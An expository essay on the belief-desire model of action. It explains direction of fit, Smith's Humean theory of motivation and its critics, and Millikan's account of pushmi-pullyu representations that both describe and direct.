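# Beliefs and desires as separate states: the indicative and imperative functions of the mind in practical reasoning

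## What beliefs and desires do, and why neither is thought to move anyone alone

People ordinarily explain what someone did by citing what that person believed and wanted. A belief is a state of mind that represents how things are, and a desire is one that represents something to bring about. Philosophers call this the belief-desire model of action, and it usually includes the claim that neither kind of state produces an action without the other. Some philosophers also argue that a creature can work out how to reach its goals only if it holds its information and its goals in separate states, so that it can have either one without the other. If they are right, this separation is part of what human reasoning is, and an animal that lacks it does not reason in that way.

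A woman takes an umbrella from her hall closet before leaving the house. Ruth Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, uses a case like this, with a belief that there is an umbrella in the hall closet and a desire to keep off the rain. Together they explain the trip to the closet, but neither explains it alone. She has presumably had the belief for months and left the closet shut on many dry days. Someone who has the desire but doesn't know where to find an umbrella might search the car, borrow a coat or wait in the doorway.

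The same belief can lead to different actions if the desire changes. If the woman wants to do her neighbour a favour, her belief that the umbrella is in the closet leads her to take it next door. If she wants to feel the rain on her face, she walks past the closet. Changing her belief also changes what she does. If she still wants to stay dry but thinks she left the umbrella at the office, she puts on a raincoat. Her action depends on what she believes, whether or not it is true. If she wants to stay dry and believes the umbrella is in the closet, she will go there even if a friend borrowed it yesterday without telling her.

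### One list with two uses

Beliefs and desires do different jobs. The standard illustration comes from the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, whose book *Intention* appeared in 1957. As the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts it, a shopper has a list of things to buy, and a detective following the shopper lists what goes into the basket. The two lists may match word for word. But if the shopper's list has butter on it and the basket contains margarine, the mistake is in the shopping, and the shopper corrects it by going back for butter. It would be absurd to change the list to "margarine" instead. The detective, however, should make that change if the detective's list has butter where the basket has margarine.

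Millikan reduces the story to a single list of groceries that someone might use either for shopping or as an inventory. Its use, rather than its wording, determines which it is. A representation has an indicative function (Millikan also writes "descriptive") when its job is to match how things are, and an imperative or "directive" function when its job is to get things to match it. The terms come from grammar, where statements are in the indicative mood and commands in the imperative. On this view, beliefs have an indicative function, like the inventory, and desires have an imperative one, like the shopping list.

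Philosophers now call the contrast a difference in direction of fit. When mind and world don't match, a belief should change to fit the world, but the world should change to fit a desire. The woman who opens the closet and finds it empty should stop believing that there is an umbrella inside. But if she steps outside and gets wet, she has a reason to do something about it, not to stop wanting to be dry. The idea is easy to grasp but hard to state exactly, because it depends so heavily on the word "should". If one person predicts that the rain will stop by noon, another only wants it to, and it rains all afternoon, neither state matches the world, but only the person who made the prediction was wrong. Michael Smith, a leading defender of the belief-desire model, later tried to explain the difference by how each state responds to evidence instead of by what should change.

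A desire can have a function that it never fulfills. Millikan points out that most desires may well go unsatisfied, and that some, such as the desire to square the circle, cannot be satisfied. They are still desires because the systems that produce them exist to move people toward what would benefit them, and sometimes do. She explains belief differently. A belief can help with many projects, and it is descriptive because a certain condition must hold for it to help in the normal way. The belief that the umbrella is in the closet can guide a trip there, but it can also be used just to work out whether a friend named Susan has returned the umbrella she borrowed. In both uses, the belief helps in the normal way only if the umbrella is in the closet.

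### Why a belief or a desire is not enough

In *Varieties of Purposive Behavior*, Millikan states that human beliefs produce no action unless they combine with suitable desires, and that human desires are "equally impotent" without beliefs about how to fulfil them. *Decoupled Representation* (2005), a philosophical blog post, describes beliefs as inert and desires as blind, meaning that beliefs alone don't motivate action and desires alone don't show how to get what is desired.

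Attempts to define desire illustrate why it is not thought to move anyone without belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theories define a desire by the actions it disposes someone to take. In the simplest version, wanting something is being disposed to act in ways that bring it about. Critics object that a woman who tends to stutter would then count as wanting to stutter. The usual version therefore adds belief, so that wanting something is being disposed to do whatever one *believes* likely to bring it about. Janet, who wants a yellow mango, is disposed to go to the fridge or the store, or to ask a friend, depending on where she thinks the mangoes are. Without her beliefs, nothing would determine which of these she is disposed to do.

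A tennis example from the philosopher Dennis Stampe complicates the claim that belief alone moves no one. A player believes that serving in a certain way will cause a double fault, and becomes so nervous that the belief brings on that very serve. Stampe meant this as an objection to the definition of desire, since the player is disposed to do what leads to a double fault but does not want one. The example also shows that a belief can cause a movement without a matching desire. Defenders of the model can accept this because their claim is about things people do for a purpose, and the player is not serving badly in order to achieve anything.

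The claim goes back to Aristotle, who asks in *De Anima* (available in English on the website Classics in the History of Psychology) what makes an animal move from place to place. He argues that thought cannot do it alone, because a person can think of something terrifying without any impulse to flee, and someone can know medicine without healing anybody. Appetite does not fully account for movement either, since people who resist temptation have the appetite and do not act on it. He concludes that mind never produces movement without appetite, whereas appetite can produce movement against what the person has calculated. This is closer to the modern claim than it looks, because Aristotle also holds that no animal has appetite without imagination, by which he means a capacity for images that all animals have in some degree. So even an appetite that overrides calculation has something to present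 its object. *On the Motion of Animals* explicitly groups imagination and sensation with mind, because all of them judge, and reduces everything that moves an animal to "mind and desire".

Discussing human choice in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle writes, "Mere reasoning, however, can never set anything going" (Standard Ebooks edition). He says that purpose comes from desire together with a calculation of means.

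The best-known defence of the view that belief alone moves no one is in David Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). In the section *Of the influencing motives of the will*, Hume argues that we reason about the world by finding out what causes what, and that these discoveries do not move us if we care about neither the cause nor the effect. When a merchant adds up his accounts with a customer, the arithmetic affects what he does only because he wants to pay his debts and go to market. The impulse to act, in Hume's words, "arises not from reason, but is only directed by it". Hume does not argue separately that passion cannot move us without reason, but he does grant reason considerable influence over where passion leads. When our reasoning about causes changes, our actions change too, and a man who longs for a fruit because he thinks it delicious stops longing for it once someone convinces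 him that it is not.

The view now called Humean differs from Hume's own on one point. Hume thought that passions do not represent anything. He writes that when he is angry, his anger no more refers to another object than being thirsty or over five feet tall does. Most philosophers today think that a desire does have a content, for instance that one stay dry. Anscombe's comparison with a shopping list makes little sense otherwise, because a list can guide a shopper only if something is written on it.

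In the 1960s Donald Davidson gave the pairing the form that much later work starts from. He held that someone who acts for a reason has a "pro attitude" toward actions of a certain kind and believes that the action in question is of that kind, and that these two states together cause the action. Everyday explanations usually mention only one of the two, because the other is obvious. "She thought it was going to rain" is enough without adding that she wanted to stay dry. Pro attitudes include cravings, moral convictions and a sense of duty, as well as what people would normally call wants. This breadth lets the model cover a man who visits a tedious relative purely because he thinks he ought to, but it also makes the model harder to test. If whatever moves a person counts as a pro attitude, the claim that belief never moves anyone without one may be true by definition.

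### The form of a practical inference

If a belief and a desire are separate, something has to bring them together before anyone acts. Philosophers call this step practical inference. In its plainest form it looks like this:

I want G.

In these conditions, doing B brings about G.

So I do B.

The middle premise is a conditional belief, which is a belief about what would happen if one did something. The woman's belief that there is an umbrella in the closet includes nothing about actions or results, so she has to combine it with other beliefs, such as that closets open and that umbrellas keep off rain. She can then conclude that if she goes to the closet and takes the umbrella, she will stay dry. This conditional is as purely indicative as the belief about the closet. It is true or false whatever she wants, and a person who hoped to get drenched could accept it and still leave the umbrella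 where it was. It also concerns an action that she has not performed and may never perform.

Someone who wants G and knows a way to get it may still not take that way, because there may be an easier one or because they may want something else more. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, Janet can be disposed to fetch a mango and still stay on the sofa. A fuller version of the pattern would compare the options and weigh the goals against each other. But even the simple version requires the reasoner to have a goal and, separately, information about what leads to it.

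In *De Motu Animalium, Chapter 7*, Aristotle compares acting with proving. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's De Motu Animalium* credits this chapter with formally introducing what scholars call the practical syllogism. When someone puts together the two premises of a scientific argument, the result is a truth that the person grasps, whereas the result of putting together two practical premises, one "of the good" and one "of the possible", is an action, provided that nothing prevents it. His shortest example is a thirsty creature that wants to drink, perceives that this is drink, and drinks at once. The example contains no explicit conditional. One could say that the creature skips over it, since Aristotle remarks that the mind does not stop over an obvious premise. Someone who thinks that walking is good for man, for example, does not pause to note "I am a man". But one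 could equally say that the creature never needed the conditional, because its thirst and perception lead straight to drinking.

His example of the coat is less open to that doubt. A man needs a covering, a coat is a covering, and so he must make a coat. To have a coat he must first have something else, and he reasons backward through a series of such conditionals until he reaches something he can do now. He starts with that step, when nothing in front of him looks like a coat.

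Combining facts with goals is also what makes separate states worth having. Millikan argues that a representation that only informs is of no ultimate use unless it can combine with one that sets a goal, and vice versa. An animal that stored pure information but could not make practical inferences would gain nothing from it. She concludes that a creature that uses either kind of representation must already be capable of practical inference.

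### A cue and a response

Much animal behaviour seems not to require separate beliefs and desires. When ants detect the oleic acid that a decaying corpse gives off, they carry the corpse out of the nest. *Decoupled Representation* treats the ant as having a single state that links the chemical to the carrying, so nobody could separate a state that represents the corpse from one that directs its removal. To reason about the matter, an ant would need one state that represented the goal, perhaps a nest free of corpses, and another that represented the fact that carrying this object outside would achieve it. Such an ant could in principle bury a corpse that was too heavy to carry, because it could keep the goal while trying another method.

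Chicks that run to their mother when she gives her food call may do so without separate beliefs and desires. Millikan notes that a chick could form the belief that there is food over there, retrieve its desire to eat, draw the practical inference, and go. She thinks it reasonable to assume that chicks do none of this and that the call "connects directly with action". She calls signals and states that both describe and direct pushmi-pullyu representations, after a two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. The philosopher Kim Sterelny, by contrast, uses "decoupled representation" for information that is not tied to any one response. A chick that responds this directly has no separate belief and desire to combine, so it does not need practical inference, but it also cannot learn from the call where the food is and put that information to some other use.

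## The Humean view: belief and desire are distinct states

An ant may carry out a corpse because of a single state that both registers the corpse and directs its removal. Smith (1987), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation*, argued that people never act from a single state of this kind when they act for a reason. He restated the argument in *The Moral Problem* (1994), and much of the later debate starts from one version or the other.

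Smith's argument concerns only motivating reasons. Holton (2009), in *Belief/Desire Psychology & The Humean Theory of Motivation*, imagines someone standing on another person's foot. He has a reason to get off, because he is hurting somebody, and on most views he has it whether or not he cares. Philosophers call this a normative reason. But if he wants to hurt the other person and believes that standing there will do it, that desire and belief are his reason for staying. Smith calls such a pair a motivating reason. It explains what a person does but may do nothing to justify it.

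Bromwich (2009), in *Clearing conceptual space for cognitivist motivational internalism*, quotes Smith's thesis that a person's motivating reason to do one thing, φ, always consists of a desire to do something, ψ, and a belief that if she did φ she would ψ, where the two are "appropriately related". For the woman with the umbrella, φ is going to the closet and ψ is staying dry. The desire and belief must be appropriately related because she could have both and never put them together. Davidson had already said something close to this, but Smith added an argument that the desire is necessary.

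### The argument from goals

Humeans needed such an argument to answer a challenge from the philosopher Mark Platts, which *How Moral Knowledge Motivates* sets out as a dilemma. People often do things because they think them right, without feeling any desire to do them. If desires must be felt, then a man who visits a tedious relative out of duty may have no desire to go, and the Humean theory is false. If desires need not be felt, it is unclear what saying that he desired to visit adds to saying that he thought the visit desirable.

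Smith responds to the first half of the dilemma by arguing that desires need not be felt. He describes a man who always buys his newspaper at a stand with mirrors and sincerely denies that he likes looking at himself. When the owner removes the mirrors, the man no longer prefers the stand. Another man thinks he wants a career in music, but loses all interest when his mother dies, because he had only wanted to please her. And a father wants his children to do well even when he isn't thinking about them. These cases are persuasive, although Holton points out that people hesitate to speak of desire where feeling is entirely absent. It sounds odd to say that a compulsive who switches on every radio he finds, with no pleasure or satisfaction, *wants* the radios on.

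The second half of the dilemma asks why anyone should suppose that an unfelt desire is present. Smith's argument from goals is meant to supply the answer:

Having a motivating reason is, among other things, having a goal.

Having a goal is being in a state that the world must fit.

Being in a state that the world must fit is desiring.

So having a motivating reason is, among other things, desiring.

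The first premise is hard to deny, since a person who acts for a reason is trying to achieve something. The claim that the world must fit a goal repeats the shopping-list idea. The argument depends mostly on the claim that only desires are states of this kind, which does not follow from the idea of a goal. Holton suggests that intentions may be an exception. They seem to move people to act, yet people can control them in a way that they cannot control desires.

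Smith is willing to replace "desire" with Davidson's "pro attitude" to include hopes and wishes. But to keep his conclusion from being true by definition, he needs a description of desire that does not depend on that conclusion and that no belief satisfies.

In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) still holds that motivating reasons are pairs of distinct desires and means-end beliefs (beliefs about what would bring about what). Some critics argue that we are moved by facts we notice, such as another person's need, and not by our own mental states. Smith grants that someone deciding whether to help attends to the need, but he thinks the need moves that person only because of a desire to help, which stays in the background. He also notes that creatures incapable of deliberation act too, though they have no such considerations to attend to.

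### Distinct existences

Humeans describe belief and desire as "distinct existences", a phrase they take from Hume. *How Moral Knowledge Motivates* explains this as the claim that, for any belief and any desire, it is possible to have one without the other. This is compatible with some beliefs and desires going together nearly all the time. Law (2007), in *The Irrelevance of Direction of Fit*, gives the example of learning that the building you are in is on fire. Almost anyone who came to believe this would at once want to get out and warn others. Humeans accept this connection, but hold that someone who did not care about burning could have the same belief and stay put.

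The claim is also compatible with reasoning changing our desires. Smith thinks we can criticise even a desire for something as an end in itself, for instance when it does not cohere with the person's other desires. Sinhababu (2009) considers the claim too weak to capture the spirit of Hume, so his stronger version adds that reasoning can produce a new desire only if it starts from a desire the person already has.

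Smith argues that belief and desire can occur separately even where they seem most closely tied. His evidence is depression, which he says can remove all of someone's motivation to pursue what is good without changing their view of what is good. Bromwich replies that he asserts this without showing it. She cites clinical research in which depressed patients also think irrationally and see themselves and their future too negatively. If so, a depressed person who no longer acts on a moral belief may no longer fully hold or understand it, so depression is weaker evidence for Smith's view than it first appears.

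Smith also has an argument that does not depend on any patient's case. He says a state that was both a belief that p and a desire that p would be "plain incoherent", because it would have to disappear and persist under the same conditions. His account of direction of fit explains why.

### How each state responds to perception

Smith wanted to describe the difference between belief and desire without the word "should". Law explains that Smith planned to use the distinction to analyse judgements about what people should do, and so could not build such judgements into it. Smith therefore describes what each state tends to do. A belief that p tends to disappear when its holder has a perception that not-p. A desire that p tends to persist through such a perception, and disposes its holder to bring p about. For example, the woman's belief about the umbrella tends to disappear when she sees an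 empty closet, while her desire to be dry tends to persist when she feels rain on her neck.

The account refers to perceptions because facts alone don't change a belief, which can stay false until the person who holds it looks or somebody tells her.

Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, describe several people whose beliefs and desires don't behave as Smith's test requires. Fred is sure that it won't rain, and he remains sure even when he sees enormous black clouds coming and agrees that it looks like rain. Jim believes that 2 + 2 = 4, and no appearance would change his mind. By Smith's test, neither of them has the belief he thinks he has. Sue roots for the 49ers, an American football team, but her loyalties follow recent results, and her desire that the team win disappears when it starts losing. By the same test, she only believed that they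 would win.

Sobel and Copp argue that even if Sue really wants to support whoever wins, she can do so only by wanting a particular team to win, and this is the desire that fails to last. They also consider Smith's suggestion that some awkward desires show up in betting, since a person who wants something should be willing to take a ticket in a lottery that offers it as a prize. This doesn't help with Sue, because she wants the 49ers to win a real contest, and a victory awarded by lottery would not be a win of that kind.

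Law adds people who are terrified of falling from a high place although they can see that they are standing on something solid, and patients whose delusions resist correction. His example of desires that lapse is what the economist Amartya Sen calls adaptive preferences. Sen reported that Indian women typically rated their own health higher than men rated theirs, although the women were no healthier by outside measures. He suggested that the women had become content with poor health because they knew they had less access to care. On Law's reading, their desire for good care went out of existence once they saw that nobody would meet it. The ratings don't quite establish this, because a woman might rate her health as good, expect no doctor, and still want one. But some desires plausibly do fade in this way, and any that do are a problem for Smith's account.

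The words "tends to" might protect Smith from all these cases, because a disposition can exist even when something blocks it. Sugar is soluble even if a lump fails to dissolve because the water is saturated, and every belief might likewise have a disposition to lapse that is occasionally blocked. Law doubts that every belief has this disposition. A teacher draws two equal lines on the board with a metre-stick, checks them, and adds the arrowheads that produce the Müller-Lyer illusion. The lines now look unequal, but the teacher isn't at all inclined to stop believing they are equal. Sobel and Copp make the same point about an experienced driver who sees what look like puddles on a hot, dry road.

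A defender could insist that the teacher's belief does have the tendency and that knowledge of the illusion blocks it. That may be so, but the defender then needs to explain what does the blocking, and the obvious answer is the teacher's belief that the appearance is misleading. The account would then use belief to explain what a belief is.

### Does the account presuppose belief?

Sobel and Copp think this problem affects every version of the account. As Bromwich quotes it, Smith wrote of a "perception that not p". To say that a driver perceives that the road is wet implies that she believes it is wet. The account would then be circular, because it would define a belief as a state that gives way to a contrary belief. In the version Sobel and Copp quote, Smith instead wrote of a perception "with the content that not p". This avoids the circularity, since a driver can see the road as wet without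 believing it is. But if she thinks the puddles are an illusion, seeing them has no tendency to change her belief that the road is dry.

They try two repairs. The first requires that the person take the perception as evidence that not-p, but taking something as evidence is itself a belief, so the account is circular again. The second says only that a belief that p gives way to *some* state with the content that not-p, without specifying the kind of state. But states other than belief also meet this condition. An intention to visit Paris may give way to a new desire not to go, and a desire to see Paris may give way to settled contentment with never having seen it.

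How much the circularity matters depends on what Smith was trying to do. The philosopher Lloyd Humberstone thought it harmless because he did not read Smith as defining belief. Sobel and Copp point out, it seems rightly, that Smith offers his conception as an answer to the question "What is a desire?" Even so, a theory may define several mental states together, by their relations to one another as well as to perception and action. Sobel and Copp allow for such a theory, in which belief and desire differ in many ways, including their roles in inference. It would preserve the distinction between belief and desire, but not the single, simple contrast Smith relies on when he says that only desires are states the world must fit.

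Stampe's tennis player, whose nerves bring about the double fault he expects, raises a different difficulty. His belief that he will double fault fits half of Smith's description of desire, since it disposes him to make p the case, but not the other half, since the belief will disappear if he sees the serve land in. By Smith's test, then, the player's state is a belief in how it responds to perception and a desire in what it leads him to do.

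### Can one notion of fit do all the work?

In the argument from goals, Smith uses direction of fit to explain what having a goal is, to show that only desires supply goals, and to rule out a state that is both a belief and a desire. Mary Clayton Coleman thinks the fundamental weakness of his defence is that no single notion of direction of fit works for all three purposes. If "the world must fit it" means only that a state sets an aim, then having a goal plausibly is being in such a state, but intentions set aims too. If the phrase means that the state endures and disposes its holder to act, it no longer follows that everyone with a goal is in such a state, since Sue has a goal for as long as she supports the 49ers.

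The charge of incoherence holds against a state that would have to both lapse and endure on the perception that not-p, but defenders of states with both directions of fit (which some philosophers call besires) need not believe in such a state. Holton's example is the belief that racism is wrong. If it moves people, it moves them to reduce racism, not to make it the case that racism is wrong. Because the fact the belief has to fit is different from the change it prompts, a single state could have both directions of fit.

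*Humeans, anti-humeans, and motivation* (1987), a reply published within months of Smith's paper, argued that he had missed the central issue. *In a Fitter Direction* recommends abandoning the metaphor of direction of fit because it makes people look for one fundamental contrast between states whose roles are more complicated. Sergio Tenenbaum's doubts begin with Anscombe's example of the shopper and the detective, which he thinks appeals to more than one intuition. In his view, direction of fit is best explained through the special tie between belief and truth, but he finds no way to do this that isn't circular. He grants that the notion sheds light on how practical enquiry differs from theoretical enquiry, but he doesn't think it yields definitions of belief and desire or explains Anscombe's example. On his account, the shopper and the detective make different mistakes in inference. A shopper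 who has butter on the list but picks up margarine goes wrong in passing from something general to something particular, whereas the detective goes wrong in arriving at something general.

### Reasons in place of tendencies

The beliefs of Fred and the delusional patients are defective in some way, which suggests that Smith gave up the word "should" too soon. Gregory (2012), in *Changing direction on direction of fit*, brings it back in terms of reasons. On this account, beliefs are states that we have reason to change in light of the world, and desires are states that give us reason to change the world. Paar (2025) applies the account to the nature of value in *Normative Direction of Fit in Fitting Attitude Theories of Value* and quotes its definition of desire. A state is a desire that P if, when P is not the case, the state gives its holder a "subjective reason" to make P the case. A subjective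 reason is roughly a reason from that person's own point of view.

This normative account deals with most of the counterexamples. Fred has reason to give up his belief even if he never does. However long Sue's desire lasts, it gives her a reason during that time to help the 49ers, if there is anything she can do. The same goes for adaptive preferences. The tennis player's belief makes him double fault but gives him no reason to. Visual illusions are a problem only for a cruder normative account, on which a belief ought to lapse whenever appearances contradict it. As Law says, the teacher ought to go on believing that the lines are equal, because the evidence supports it.

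Jim's belief that 2 + 2 = 4 is a harder case for Gregory's definition. This belief could not be false, and on a common reading, any "if" statement whose condition is impossible counts as true. The definition would then make Jim's belief a desire, unless it uses another reading of "if".

One of Sobel and Copp's two objections to normative accounts in general is that such accounts have to say what belief and desire are answerable to. If they are answerable to other mental states, the problem with perception returns. If they are answerable to the world, the account seems to assume that beliefs can be true while desires can only be satisfied, which is the difference it was supposed to explain. Gregory's definition avoids this objection as stated, since it refers only to whether P is the case. But if subjective reasons depend on what a person believes, the definition of desire still relies on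 the concept of belief.

The other objection is that norms need a basis. Sobel and Copp argue that, just as murder is wrong because of what murders are like, beliefs should track the world because of some prior fact about what beliefs are. Gregory maintains that his view avoids two of their objections. Whether it avoids this one depends on whether a belief's relation to reasons can be the most basic fact about it, and philosophers disagree about that for reasons that have little to do with desire.

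Even if the normative account succeeds, it may give Humeans less than Smith wanted. *Direction of Fit Accounts of Belief and Desire Revisited* (2010) advises Humeans to adopt a normative reading because it would save the metaphor, but warns that followers of Kant, who think that moral judgement can motivate by itself, could accept it too. Law shows why. Suppose someone will pay a man a vast sum to believe that pixies are marching along the nearest wall, and he manages it. The evidence gives him reason to drop the belief, but the money gives him reason to keep it. These reasons don't contradict each other because they are of different kinds, so one state with one content could be subject to the norms for both belief and desire. The pixie belief isn't an actual state of both kinds, since it doesn't move anyone to bring pixies to the wall, but the example shows that different norms do not by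 themselves require different states. *Might desires be beliefs about normative reasons for action?* goes further and identifies desires with a kind of belief.

### What a desire is for

Another reply shares Smith's focus on what desires do, but defines them by their function rather than their actual effects. A heart pumps blood and makes a noise, but only pumping is its function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes such accounts to Millikan and David Papineau, for whom a desire is a state with the biological function of producing actions that satisfy it.

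Stampe's objection fails against this view because, although the player's belief causes a double fault, causing double faults is not its purpose. The account also handles Fred and the delusional patients, since something can have a purpose and fulfil it badly, as a blind eye is still an eye. It does not need a special perception to which beliefs give way, so it avoids the circle that Sobel and Copp found in Smith's account. It also meets their demand for a basis for the norms. A state's purpose depends on facts about its history, and those facts can explain why the state counts as working well or badly.

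Desires that no action could fulfil are more of a problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions wanting never to have been born, and wanting a committee to decide in one's favour whatever one does. Sue's desire that the 49ers win is similar if all she can do is watch. A defender can call such states wishes rather than desires, but that seems wrong for an ordinary football fan. Or the defender can say they are desires with a function that they never fulfil, as Millikan does with the desire to square the circle.

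The functional account also leaves open whether a belief could have the function of motivating someone. The belief that something is good might have this function, and then it would count as a desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several ways to resist this, such as appealing to a general theory of belief on which no belief can motivate, or adding a disposition to pleasure to the definition of desire. Each requires more than the idea of a function, because that idea allows a single state to have the functions of both matching how things are and getting something done.

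## Millikan's view: the earliest representations both describe and direct

Smith argued that no state could be both a belief and a desire with the same content. Millikan thinks that the simplest representations both describe the world and direct action, and that separate beliefs and desires came later and need more machinery. Her case depends on a theory of what makes something a representation, which she builds from the biological idea of function.

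### What a representation is for

In Millikan's terms, the proper function of a type of thing is what things of that type have done that explains why they continue to be reproduced. A thing can have a function that it rarely performs. Any object that moves too close to the eye triggers the eyeblink reflex, and most blinks may keep nothing out. The reflex still has the function of keeping things out of the eye, because the few blinks that did so helped earlier animals survive and pass the reflex on.

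An animal's history also determines which of the things it is doing count as its purpose. In *Varieties of Purposive Behavior*, Millikan describes a mouse named Amos, who runs across her kitchen floor away from a cat. He is also running toward a broom and toward London. Getting away from predators helped earlier mice survive, but approaching large cities did not. So the purpose of the running is to get away from the cat, whether or not Amos has that in mind.

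Millikan argues that a desire can have a function even if it never helped anyone's ancestors survive, as with the desire to climb Mount Everest backward. She compares such desires to a chameleon's colour. A mechanism in the chameleon's skin matches its colour to its surroundings, which hides it from predators. If the animal sits on a surface of a shade that no chameleon has met before, its new colour still has the function of hiding it, because that is what the mechanism is for. Beliefs and desires likewise get their functions from the mechanisms that produce and use them.

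Polo Camacho and Symons (2021), in *Millikan's biological explanation of mental representation*, discuss a related worry that evolution cannot have prepared anyone to think about toasters or smartphones. They describe a reply by the philosophers Justin Garson and David Papineau, who draw on Millikan's later work to argue that learning is also a kind of selection, so a person can acquire new ways of tracking things within one lifetime.

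Millikan uses this idea of function to define the difference between imperative and indicative representations. An imperative representation has the function of guiding its user to bring about what it represents, as a blueprint guides a builder. An indicative representation represents what must be so for its user to succeed in the normal way. Suppose the woman who wants to stay dry finds a raincoat in the closet instead of an umbrella. Her false belief that the umbrella was there helped her by luck, whereas beliefs like hers have normally helped people because they were true.

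A single representation can easily meet both definitions, and the effect it is supposed to have does not have to be the same as the condition its success depends on.

### The hen's call and the bee's dance

When a hen finds food she calls, and her chicks run to her. Millikan assumes that natural selection favoured the call only because it brings chicks to the food and so feeds them. Since producing that effect is its function, the call has an imperative content, something like "come here now and eat". But running to the hen feeds a chick only if there is food beside her, so the call also has an indicative content, something like "here's food now".

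The call can fail as a description without failing as a directive, and vice versa. If the hen gives her food call over a pebble, the description is false, but the chicks may still run to her as directed. If she calls over a worm while a hawk is keeping the chicks under a bush, the description is true, but none of the chicks comes.

The chick needs no inference to find the food, because the hen calls from where the food is and the chick runs to where the call comes from. In Millikan's words, "where the hen finds food, there the chick will go". Natural selection only had to produce chicks that run toward the call.

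Millikan also counts the alarm calls of vervet monkeys as pushmi-pullyu signals. *Teleosemantics*, a chapter in *How Biology Shapes Philosophy*, reports that vervets in Kenya run into trees when they hear the leopard call, look up at the eagle call, and look down at the snake call. On this view, the responses determine what the calls represent. The first call means a leopard because a leopard's presence makes running into a tree the right response.

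A honeybee that has found nectar dances in the hive, and the angle of the dance corresponds to the direction of the nectar. Other bees follow the dance and fly off in that direction. The dance therefore both describes where the nectar is and directs the bees to go there, and no part of it does only one of these things. Millikan mentions evidence that the dance first causes a bee to mark the nectar on an inner map. She argues that if the bee uses this mark only to fly to the spot and collect nectar, the mark is a pushmi-pullyu representation too. Whether an animal has information that is separate from direction therefore depends on what it can do with its map, not just on having one.

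English translations can be misleading in all these cases. A frog has cells that fire when something like a fly crosses its view, and one could translate the firing as "There's a fly here now" or as "Quick, snap here now". Millikan thinks neither translation is accurate. To mean that there is a fly here, the firing would have to contrast with a possible signal meaning that there is no fly here, and the frog has none. The bee's dance has the same limitation. Two bees that dance in different directions do not contradict each other, since there may well be nectar in both places.

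### Why the undivided states came first

Millikan holds that a pushmi-pullyu representation, such as the hen's call, is more primitive than either a pure description or a pure direction, and is not just two messages that arrive together. Someone who hears "There's soup in the kitchen, and you should come and eat" can keep the first half and ignore the second, perhaps to tell a guest where the soup is. A chick cannot split the hen's call in this way, since it would need a separate indicative state to do so.

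Millikan argues that pushmi-pullyu representations came first because they do not require practical inference, whereas an animal can use pure information or pure goals only if it can connect them through practical inference. Natural selection could not favour a record that there is food by the barn if the record never affected what the animal did, or a standing goal of being fed if the animal could not link it to information about where food is. Millikan adds that organisms often become more complex when a structure with several purposes develops into more specialised ones, so she expects states dedicated to facts or to goals to appear later than states that serve both functions.

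"Already in place" is slightly too strong, because practical inference would be just as useless to an animal that had no separate facts and goals to combine. Separate representations of facts, separate representations of goals, and practical inference seem more likely to have developed together, perhaps by small steps from states that had begun to serve more than one response. Still, a chick that runs toward a call needs none of the three, which is enough to support the claim that undivided states are simpler and could have come first.

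Millikan thinks the two functions have separated in humans. Her paper *Biosemantics* (1989), as Polo Camacho and Symons quote it, already says that "Human beliefs are not tied directly to actions". She suggests there that human cognition began as a response to very simple environmental demands, and that the solution turned out to be "elegant, supremely general, and powerful".

According to the lecture notes *Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"*, the paper finds six differences between human representations and simple signals, and the separation is only one of them. A beaver's tail slap on the water warns of danger here and now, because the time and place of the slap stand for the time and place of the danger. People can represent things that are far from the representation. They can also store representations for later, draw inferences from them, keep track of whether two of them concern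 the same thing, and deny them. The sixth difference is that people have pure imperatives.

Millikan gives special weight to negation. An animal whose representations could never contradict one another could discover a misunderstanding only by acting and failing. It could learn new concepts only if they were tied directly to action. This complicates the claim that an animal can't reason about its goals because its states are undivided. A frog that lacks separate beliefs and desires also lacks negation, and probably most of the other items on the list, so its failure to reason could have several causes.

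### Intentions, manners and meetings

Humans may still use pushmi-pullyu representations. Millikan proposes that where one would serve a purpose as well as separate states would, we should first suppose that it does. The psychologist James Gibson held that people and animals perceive affordances, which are opportunities for action, such as a gap to walk through or a handle to grasp. On Millikan's reading, seeing a staircase both represents how the steps are arranged and shows how to climb them. She also cites cells in a monkey's brain that fire both when the monkey is about to pick up a small piece of food with its fingers and when it sees another monkey do so. She speculates that young children imitate people using representations that both picture what someone else is doing and direct the child to do the same.

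Her main example is intention. If a woman intends to visit her neighbour at noon, her intention has the function of getting her there. But if someone invites her to lunch, she also needs to know where she will be at noon. Millikan thinks the brain uses the intention a second time, as a description, because storing a separate prediction would waste space when it already has a representation of what she is definitely going to do. This would explain why people find it so plausible that nobody can sincerely intend to do something without believing that they will do it. On her view, this connection comes from how the brain works and not from the meaning of the word "intend".

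The hen's call describes one thing (there is food) and directs another (come and eat), whereas the woman's intention describes and directs the same thing, her visit. Her intention is therefore close to the state that Smith called incoherent, which would have to both disappear and persist in response to the same perception. It avoids this problem most of the time because it concerns the future, and she cannot perceive at ten o'clock that she is not at her neighbour's at noon. An intention is more like a belief than a desire in how it responds to news that it won't be fulfilled. If the neighbour phones to say that she will be away, the woman normally gives up the intention, though she may still want to see her.

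The evidence that intentions are undivided states is weaker than the evidence for the hen's call. A person can intend to catch a train while seriously doubting that she will make it. If such cases are real intentions, either some intentions lack the descriptive part or that part is much weaker than a belief. The argument from economy shows only that reusing one state would be more efficient.

Millikan also suggests that people grasp many social norms without distinguishing what people do from what people should do. Some of these norms apply to everyone in a society, such as driving on the right or keeping quiet at concerts, while others depend on a person's role. The chair of a meeting calls it to order but does not vote, and pupils raise their hands while teachers speak freely. A person who thinks "this is what teachers do" has an expectation about teachers and, if they are a teacher, a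 guide to their own behaviour. Since everyone's expectations then match what everyone does, the group can coordinate without anyone reasoning about it. Millikan suspects that society would hold together less well if people did not think in this way much of the time, although she grants that they can also distinguish the two when they examine a norm.

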